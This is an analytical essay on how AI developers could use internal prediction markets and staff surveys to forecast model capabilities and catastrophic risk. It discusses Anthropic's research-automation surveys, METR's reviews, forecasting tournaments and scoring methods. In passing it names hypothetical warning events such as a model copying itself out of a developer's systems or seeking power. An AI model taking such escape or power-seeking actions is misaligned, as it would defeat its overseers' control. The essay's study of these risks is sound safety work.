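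Suppose the market price is 25%, an optimist believes the chance of success is 40%, and a pessimist believes it is 14%. A modest effort that multiplies the odds of success by 1.1 raises the optimist's estimate by about 2.3 points, while an equal effort against the project lowers the pessimist's by only about 1.1 points. The optimist therefore has more reason to try, and the market makes an unlikely project slightly more likely to succeed. When success is already likely, the pessimist's estimate is closer to even odds, so the market makes the project slightly more likely to fail.

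Hardly anyone would sabotage the project that pays her salary to win a $50 prize. The risk grows with the stakes, which is a good reason not to use very large prizes to strengthen weak incentives. Prediction polls carry the same risk, since an employee who gave a project a 10% chance of success gets a better score if it fails. Full anonymity makes sabotage harder to investigate. An administrator who knows the names can at least check whether the person who delayed the final test had bet on a delay.

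### How a team of eight gives itself away

Removing names from forecasts does not always hide who made them. Suppose a team of five engineers, two testers and a manager forecasts the chance that a product will pass its tests. The company publishes the average forecast for the whole team (62.5%), the engineers (70%) and the testers (30%), but withholds the manager's forecast because she is the only person in her group. Anyone who knows the size of each group can still calculate that she answered 90%.

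Anyone can work out the manager's answer. The eight answers add up to 500, the engineers' to 350 and the testers' to 60, so the manager said 90%. The testers can work out each other's answers just as easily. If one of them said 45%, she knows that her colleague said 15%. If the colleague then leaves and everybody else repeats their answers the next month, the team's average rises to 69.3%, and even people who never saw the breakdown can work out that he said 15%.

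Groups that agree are exposed too. If all five engineers say 10%, their average reveals every answer.

A stable pseudonym is useful because it builds up a long track record, but that record can gradually reveal who is behind it. In a company of 100, a colleague may notice that the person using one pseudonym never trades on Fridays, knows a lot about the payment system and started trading in March. If each of these clues fits one employee in five, and the clues are unrelated, only about one employee will fit all three.

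A sensible minimum is ten people in every group for which the company publishes a figure. When one published group contains another, the people left over should also number at least ten, because otherwise subtraction could reveal one person's forecast. If nine people say 80% and one says 10%, the average is 73%. Readers may suspect that somebody disagreed, but they can't tell from the average which of the ten it was. Ten is only a rule of thumb, and a company should also round its figures and avoid publishing a new average each time somebody joins or leaves.

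Under this rule, a team of eight gets no published figure of its own and no breakdown by role. That matters because the breakdown was the most valuable part of Feynman's evidence. He had answers from three engineers and one manager, and averaging them would have hidden the disagreement he was looking for. NASA was large enough to have compared hundreds of engineers with dozens of managers. A small team could instead send its answers to an outside administrator, who could ask people with unusual forecasts for their reasons and pass those on in her own words.

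## What is known about the forecasts of staff at AI developers?

No AI developer is publicly known to run an internal prediction market, or a scored prediction poll, on the safety of its models. One could exist, since companies seldom publicize internal forecasts. The closest known system is Google's Gleangen, but the questions employees have described are not about safety.

Developers ask their staff what new models can do, and Anthropic has used the answers as evidence that the risk from a model was low. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, which reports its surveys in risk reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. The public therefore knows little about how staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind see their models.

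Staff forecasts would also need an official forecast to be compared with, and Anthropic states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that severe misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely" to be present throughout a model without anyone knowing. As with the US intelligence reports, readers could differ widely over what probability such words imply.

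### Sixteen people and one question

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of the company's own AI researchers. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that safety work could not keep up. Recent models had already passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill, so the company relied mainly on a staff survey with 16 respondents, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models.

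The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five chose something higher. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been forecasting something else or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

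METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence.

The scale was the survey's main weakness. Someone who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. If the five higher answers meant at least 50%, the initial answers were consistent with an average forecast anywhere from 16% to 66%. After the follow-up, the fifteen remaining answers were consistent with an average anywhere from zero to just under 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

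The wording also favoured a low answer. The survey's title named the safety threshold, and staff read in its opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs on ruling the threshold in or out. The key question was in a table that asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so an employee who did expect them had to contradict the question.

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, which could make the count less accurate. Suppose that one in five people misread the question, whichever way they answered. Then one of the five high answers and about two of the eleven low ones would be mistakes, and the correct number of high answers would be about six. Checking only the high answers would lower the count from five to four, further from the correct number.

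Direct messages to respondents are possible only if the company knows who gave which answer. METR thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no reason in the summaries it received to suspect strong pressure in this case. Another questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, first asks for the respondent's name, then for their team, years of experience and when they joined. Those details would identify many people even without the name. A survey of working habits hardly needs anonymity, but the same design would not protect someone who thought a model was too dangerous to release.

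### The survey on the next model

In the system card for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported asking 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Counting the first person as 100% and the other thirteen as zero, the group's average forecast was at least about 17%.

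Anthropic called these results consistent with the model not being such a replacement. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong test. The answers could rule out the model being a replacement only if they were inconsistent with it being one, and they were not.

Anthropic also wrote that it had not discussed the question with the respondents, but suspected that their numbers would go down if it did, as they had the time before. The company deserves credit for publishing the awkward answers unchanged, though it had in effect already discounted them.

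Anthropic also gave the survey less weight this time. It relied mainly on its daily experience of using the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, formed a judgment from that experience after talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to make the basis for that judgment clear to outsiders. The officer combined colleagues' opinions, as a prediction poll does, but recorded no numbers that anyone could later score.

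An investigation by Anthropic gave some reason to discount early enthusiasm about Mythos. In the first weeks of use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic noted that it had mainly examined positive claims, so the exercise could not show how often staff had underrated the model.

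### How much faster do employees think they work?

Anthropic's staff have reported growing gains from using Claude. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported a 50% productivity gain, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Heavy users of a later model, Opus 4.5, reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of over 3x. The LessWrong user wunan quotes these figures from a researcher who suspected they were inflated. With Mythos, the average was about 4x. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns* gives roughly the same figure for a survey of 130 staff in May 2026.

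It is unclear what "four times" means. An employee may mean that her current tasks, including some she would not bother to do by hand, would take four times as long without AI. Or she may be making the much stronger claim that AI helps the company as much as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a guess of about 1.55 for the true figure in this stronger sense.

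Redwood's article also gives a rough way to convert this figure into the speed of AI progress. If staff work $L$ times as fast and have the same computing power for experiments, then

$$\text{speed of progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The final third comes from larger training runs and does not depend on how fast people work. If people work 1.55 times as fast with AI help, as the author guesses, AI progress would be about 18% faster than without it. Working four times as fast would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would require working about 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported. The company and its critics would draw very different conclusions from the same survey, even if every employee answered honestly.

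People can also misjudge their own speed. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and it randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. They had no product to defend, so the error was probably sincere. METR cited its experience with such trials as a reason to doubt that respondents to Anthropic's survey were well calibrated.

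The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about how AI affects developers now. METR later tried to measure the effect again, but by February 2026, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so METR thought its new estimate was likely too low.

METR also asked people to estimate how much AI had increased the value of their work. In results from May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. If so, learning about past mistakes may make people more cautious, though nobody has shown that METR's staff were more accurate.

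### What METR found inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark scores gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

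METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI help alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times its original level. By Redwood's formula, staff would have to be working almost four times as fast to produce that gain, which is close to what they had reported in the spring. The calculation is very rough, and other values that Redwood considers plausible give multiples from roughly 3 to more than 11. Still, it suggests that the employees may have exaggerated less than their critics supposed.

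METR's work also allows a rare comparison of a developer's public statements with what it had written privately. Anthropic set its warning threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic judged it had not reached this threshold, though it was less confident than before.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August report was less reassuring. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was that progress was just under two times as fast. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

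The figure is 1.97, but a reader told only that it is below two might well imagine 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models was low, as Anthropic believed, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

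Anthropic's senior staff also disagreed about the August report. The company had its model, Claude, review the document and published the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude's review described the decision to raise the risk level as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Readers did not learn how many people were on each side or what probabilities they had in mind.

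Outsiders cannot check much of METR's work. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal. The terms had been stricter for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal report and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing from their review.

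### Insiders, outsiders and the pace of AI

Outside forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that by June 2022 the best AI system would solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The best system solved 50.3%. Their forecasts for June 2023 were reasonably accurate on mathematics but far too low on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

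A long-range forecasting tournament in 2022 included questions on the same two tests. The AI experts' forecasts looked somewhat better than the superforecasters', though the experts were probably overconfident too. One person who took part in both contests later wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. Rules on confidential information, like those that keep employees from betting on public markets, therefore exclude some of the best-informed people from outside forecasts.

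This evidence does not show how accurately developers' staff forecast. The experts in the tournament did not all work at AI companies, and no developer seems to have published scored forecasts by its own staff.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its employees and the American public mostly the same questions about AI, and it published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expected the same of their own jobs.

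The survey had 1,334 responses from staff and 10,980 from the public, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees by October, so well over half of them are missing from the results. If every missing employee had said no, the staff figure would have been about 35%, slightly below the public's. That is very unlikely, but people excited about AI may well have been more willing to answer.

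Either better information or bias among the staff could explain the large gap between the two groups' forecasts. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but the staff use newer models and see research before the public does. They have also chosen to work at a company that succeeds if AI advances quickly, and many of them probably own shares in it. Scoring the forecasts in 2030 would help to distinguish the two explanations, if somebody decides beforehand what counts as a Nobel-level discovery and who will judge it.

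### Expecting powerful AI is not the same as expecting safe AI

Someone who expects AI to advance quickly may be more worried about it than a colleague who expects little progress. There is a hint of this in the expectations survey, where people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

In safety assessments, overrating a model's abilities can make its risk look larger. A company that wants to release a model would find it convenient if the model could not yet replace the company's researchers, so optimism bias on this question would lead staff to understate what the model can do. An employee who underrates Claude to protect a release date, for example, pushes the estimated risk down.

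The two surveys in the Mythos system card show how this could work. Staff who say that the model makes them four times as productive help to sell it, and staff who say that it can't replace a junior colleague help to clear it for release. Both answers may be true, but a company could not correct for any bias by lowering every staff estimate of the model's abilities, because that would make the safety assessment more lenient.

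Nobody has published a survey of how likely a developer's staff think it is that one of its models will cause serious harm. The surveys on research automation come closest, but they cover only one ability that could contribute to harm. Since the bias in Google employees' forecasts differed so much between deadlines and demand, a good record of forecasting capabilities would be weak evidence of a good record of forecasting safety.

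### Can staff say what they think?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said the researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

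The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to enforce rules on confidential information, but this can easily conflict with a safety researcher's need to tell an outside evaluator unwelcome things. The people who expressed fear of a chilling effect had just lost their jobs, and nobody has published a survey of the colleagues who remain. Whichever account is true, an employee who thinks the researchers lost their jobs for candour has reason to give a less candid forecast the next time the company asks for one, especially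 if her name is on it.

Anthropic's way of working is an obstacle to anonymous forecasting. According to a company study that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes, its AI-heavy workplace discourages private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages, because others cannot see it. This helps AI agents and colleagues follow the work, but it leaves employees fewer places to voice doubts without creating a record. One employee also spoke of "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible. Anonymous forecasting would have to be a deliberate exception to these habits, and employees would need to believe that the company's systems could not trace their forecasts.

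## How can a question about an AI catastrophe be scored?

Since nobody can usefully score forecasts of an AI catastrophe by waiting to see whether it happens, a company can score forecasts of smaller, earlier events or pay people for predicting one another's answers. But the smaller events may reveal little about the catastrophe, and people who predict one another's answers can all be paid for the same mistake.

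### Contracts that nobody expects to collect on

An employee who puts the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2050 at 10% should in principle pay up to 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. But if it does happen, she and the people who owe her the dollar will probably be dead. If she thinks she would have only a 1% chance of collecting after such a catastrophe, the contract is worth a tenth of a cent to her. It would be worth the same to a colleague who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and was sure of collecting, so a price near zero is compatible with both beliefs.

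The opposite contract, on "no catastrophe", has the same problem. It pays in every future where she can spend the money, so it looks like a safe purchase at almost any price below $1, however worried she is.

After a disaster short of extinction, there would still be traders to pay, but the company running the market might not pay them. An AI developer whose model had just caused thousands of deaths might be bankrupt, and settling its internal market would not be a priority. An outside trustee could hold the prize money in advance, but that would not help with extinction, because nobody would be left to collect it.

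A distant payout date also distorts the price. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 2050 is worth about 31 cents today, and a dollar due in 2100 less than 3 cents. Suppose the market price implies a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and an employee thinks the chance is 1%. She can buy "no catastrophe" for 90 cents and expects 99 cents back (ignoring the problem of collecting), a gain of 10% over 24 years, or about 0.4% a year. A savings account would pay her more, so she doesn't bet, and her view doesn't affect the price.

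Discounting can therefore keep the price of an unlikely disaster too high, while the difficulty of collecting winnings after a disaster pushes it too low, and an observer can't tell which error is larger. A market could pay interest on the stakes, and a prediction poll ties up no money. But few employees will work hard for a score they will receive decades after leaving the company.

### How many questions does it take to test a small probability?

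Suppose that 1% of model releases lead to a serious incident. One forecaster says 1% each time and another says 0.1%. The second forecaster understates the risk tenfold, but their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. If a company paid forecasters $1 less for every 0.01 added to their Brier scores, the understatement would cost the second forecaster less than a cent per question on average.

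The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, separates the two forecasters more clearly. The expected gap is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.014$$

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring. Under this rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen gets a score of minus infinity. She can never recover from that, though she could under the Brier score. A company would probably want to set a lowest permitted forecast, so that one careless forecast of zero does not outweigh years of good forecasts.

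Even so, a gap of 0.014 is tiny. For the results to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1, the gaps have to add up to ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes 213 independent questions on average. The outcome could still easily mislead:

| Incidents in 213 releases | Chance of this result | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | The 0.1% forecast, by 7 to 1 |
| One | 25% | The 1% forecast, by 1.5 to 1 |
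| Two | 27% | The 1% forecast, by 15 to 1 |
| Three or more | 36% | The 1% forecast, by about 150 to 1 or more |

More than a third of the time, the company would either learn almost nothing or mistake the worse forecaster for the better one. No developer has 213 major releases to learn from, and asking 213 questions about one model would not help much, because a single hidden flaw could affect many of the answers.

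Forecasters can be tested much faster on more common events. If the true rate is 30%, it takes about 36 questions to separate a forecast of 30% from one of 50% by the same 20 to 1 ratio. This is the main argument for asking about near-term indicators, which are smaller events that seem connected to the catastrophe. Karger and his co-authors suggest choosing a set of indicators that are each closely related to the long-run risk but not to one another.

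### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest trial of this approach ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some with answers due within two years and others about the world in 2100. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

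The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced no embarrassment if the outcome in 2100 proved them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but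 not about the next few years.

The format may also have contributed. In comments under the institute's announcement, several participants complained that the written exchanges were slow, and one said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI (about 42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters).

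Waiting until 2100 would not settle the disagreement between the superforecasters, who put the chance of AI causing extinction by then at 0.38%, and the experts, who put it at 3%. If no such extinction has happened, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'.

The nearer-term questions were supposed to help with scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 38 that had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts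 8.6%.

The data do not show that the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk is more accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, from AI or anything else.

The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. These formulas do well when most questions concern slow changes or rare events, but they would do badly at predicting a sudden break with the past, such as a catastrophe.

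The indicators had a more basic problem. The people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 of the shorter-run questions. If both groups predict the same thing for 2030, the result can't show which of them is right about 2100.

The wording of a question may matter more than who answers it. In a survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when people were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, and expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. An AI developer that asks its staff for small probabilities should therefore test both versions of the question before relying on either.

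### Finding early events that would change minds

A conditional tree is a way to look for better indicators. Researchers ask people which early events would most change their long-range forecast, then turn those events into questions.

For example, suppose an employee puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will copy itself out of a developer's systems by 2030. She would raise her long-range forecast to 13% if that happened and lower it to 3% if it did not. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. On average, learning whether a model had copied itself out by 2030 would move her forecast by 3.2 percentage points.

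She might also say that her forecast would jump to 50% if a model seized control of a national power grid by 2030. But if she gives that event only one chance in a thousand, she should expect the answer to move her forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points. A good question needs an event that is both informative and reasonably likely.

In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues proposed to measure a question by the Evidence Ratio, which is

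$$\frac{\left|\text{average forecast if A happens} - \text{average forecast if it does not}\right|}{\text{typical disagreement among forecasters within each case}}$$

A question can be scored by taking the difference between forecasters' average probability of an AI catastrophe after a yes and after a no, then dividing it by the average standard deviation of their forecasts in the two cases, plus a small constant. If forecasters would say 12% on average after a yes and 3% after a no, and the average standard deviation is 4.5 points, the ratio is about 2. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series gets a ratio near zero, because the answer should not change anybody's mind about AI. The formula leaves out how likely the event is, so a question about the seizure of the power grid could score very well even if the event is very unlikely.

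In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a measure that includes that likelihood. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their forecast of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For comparison, they also rated some of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms.

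| Question | Where it came from | Share of the maximum possible information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an expensive AI that seeks power (by 2050) | Interviews | 1.59% |
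| A programme to align very capable AI succeeds | Platform | 0.28% |
| A well-known bet on the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025), so popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter. But even the best question provided only about 6% of the maximum information. Developers would also want an earlier warning than that question offers, because it is about a disaster in which many people have already died.

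The study was also small and labour-intensive, with more than 20 long interviews and only eight raters, all fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts preferred different questions, including ones about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. A developer's staff would probably choose another set. If they share a mistaken theory of how AI could go wrong, their tree will include the events that matter in that theory and omit the ones that should worry them.

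The method also relies on people's predictions of how they would react to news. Someone who says that a power-seeking model would triple her estimate may explain it away when one appears. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions start to come due in 2030.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Conditional questions are harder to use for choosing between actions. A company might ask how likely a serious incident is if it releases a model on schedule, and how likely if it tests the model for another month first. If the company treats the difference between the answers as the effect of the extra month, it may be wrong about whether the extra month raises or lowers the risk.

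Suppose half of a company's new models are fairly safe, with a 2% chance of an incident, and half are worrying, with a 20% chance. An extra month of testing would halve either risk. The company delays only the worrying models. A well-informed forecaster who doesn't yet know which kind the next model is will correctly forecast a 2% chance of an incident if it comes out on schedule and a 10% chance if it comes out late. Delay appears to make an incident five times as likely, although it halves the risk.

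Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give a similar example from the pandemic in *Reciprocal Scoring*. A forecaster convinced that a mask mandate saves lives may still predict more deaths if one is imposed, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. They recommend asking what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with an ordinary forecast.

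This question is about the right quantity, but nobody can score the answer, because the company will either delay this release or not and can never observe both results. Most questions about what a safety measure achieved can't be scored for the same reason.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring was designed for questions that nobody can score against an outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. They can score the forecasts within days, even if the question is about 2100. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has reason to do the same, because the truth is the most obvious answer for both groups to converge on.

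Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in June 2021 on ten questions about things like oil prices, the weather and Covid cases at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three kinds of scoring and also recruited 17 superforecasters. More negative figures in the table mean greater accuracy.

| How people were scored | Number | Median error, main forecast | Median error, full range of forecasts |
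|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Against what happened | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Against the superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, against what happened | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on the main measure as those scored on the outcome, but slightly worse on the full range of forecasts (p = 0.03). Both groups did better than people who had no reason to be accurate.

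The experiment's conditions favored the method more than a safety question would. Participants were trying to match the forecasts of superforecasters, who were earning prizes for predicting the real outcome, which was less than four weeks away. Participants could therefore expect those forecasts to be close to the truth. But if half of a company's staff predict the other half's forecast of a catastrophe, neither half is scored against a real outcome.

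The theory behind the method shows what can go wrong. In the researchers' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight $\alpha$ and about the prize for matching others with weight $\pi$. Her best answer is

$$f = \frac{\alpha \times \text{her own estimate} + \pi \times \text{the answer she expects from others}}{\alpha + \pi}$$

The two estimates match in the model because everyone's information is unbiased. But suppose that a company's staff generally believe a risk is 5%, and one engineer has good reason to think it is 20%. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, she will say 8%. The method would reward her for moving toward an error she had noticed, and a larger prize would bring her answer even closer to 5%.

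Karger and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend using forecasters with strong records, whom others will not expect to be biased. They also discuss private information, such as an obscure article. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so a forecaster can safely use it. Inside an AI developer, however, the most valuable information may be a test result that only a few people have seen. If each person on the other team has a 1% chance of hearing about it, there is a 61% chance that all 50 miss it, and an engineer who knows about it does better by ignoring it.

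In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect Covid deaths, and their answers converged. But the 2022 report on existential risk acknowledges that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament illustrates the difficulty. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the people who best understand their opponents' arguments see less risk.

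Another possible explanation is that most people assume others think roughly as they do. A participant whose own forecast is near the middle will predict the others well without understanding their arguments, while a participant who says 32% will predict them badly even if 32% is correct. The journal version of the tournament's results found that the people most worried about AI did overestimate how worried others were.

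### Markets that settle at their own last price

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a self-resolving market, which applies a similar idea to trading. People trade in turn with an automated market maker, and after each trade the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last few traders receive a flat fee, and the other traders' contracts pay out at the final price, whatever happens in the world.

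The employee in the earlier example buys 40.5 contracts for 22.3 units, which moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60. If the last trader leaves the price at 0.70, her contracts pay 28.4 units, for a profit of 6.1. If the price ends back at 0.50, she loses about 2. She earns money by moving the price towards where better-informed people will later put it.

The gap between her trade and the final trade is needed because she could otherwise profit by misleading the next trader. The researchers give the example of a trader who believes the probability is 49% but says 99%. If the next trader believes her, knows little and sets the final price, she earns much more by lying than by telling the truth. The lie has less effect when enough people with their own information trade in between. A company that wants about 40 scored traders and a gap of ten would give the market a 2% chance of closing after each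 trade.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest trading is then an equilibrium: nobody gains by lying as long as the others are honest. They assume that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that each person's information is independent of the others', given the truth. Employees who have all read the same reassuring status report do not meet the independence assumption.

Suppose the same engineer thinks a risk is 20% when her colleagues think it is 5%. With the market maker's constant $b$ at 100, raising the price from 0.05 to 0.20 costs her 17.2 units and gives her 155.8 contracts. In an ordinary market, if she is right about the risk, the contracts will pay 31.2 units on average, for a profit of 14.0. In a self-resolving market, the colleagues who trade after her may not know what she knows, and unless she convinces them, they may push the price back to 0.05. Her contracts would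 then pay 7.8 units, and she would lose 9.4 even if she were right about the risk.

Everyone could also tacitly agree to leave the price where it started. The design discourages this but can't prevent it, since people earn nothing for leaving the price unchanged.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is much more sceptical. It calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value and sees no reason to expect it to work. That is too harsh, because the proof supplies a reason, although it depends on demanding assumptions. The review is more convincing about the evidence. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their winnings, so it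 did not test self-resolution. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experiments the most important next step.

For an AI developer, both methods work best for finding out what staff collectively believe. They cannot show whether that belief is correct, and both penalize the lone dissenter, whose view the company most needs to hear. If the reference group came from outside the company, one shared error would be less likely to determine everyone's reward.

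### Five questions for an AI developer

A developer would learn more from questions that real events can settle within a year. Here are five that it could put to its staff early in 2027:

| Question | Deadline | Data source | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company release a new model to the public without first publishing every report that its safety policy of 1 January 2027 requires? | 30 September 2027 | An archived copy of the policy, and the dates on the published reports | A law firm that does no other work for the company |
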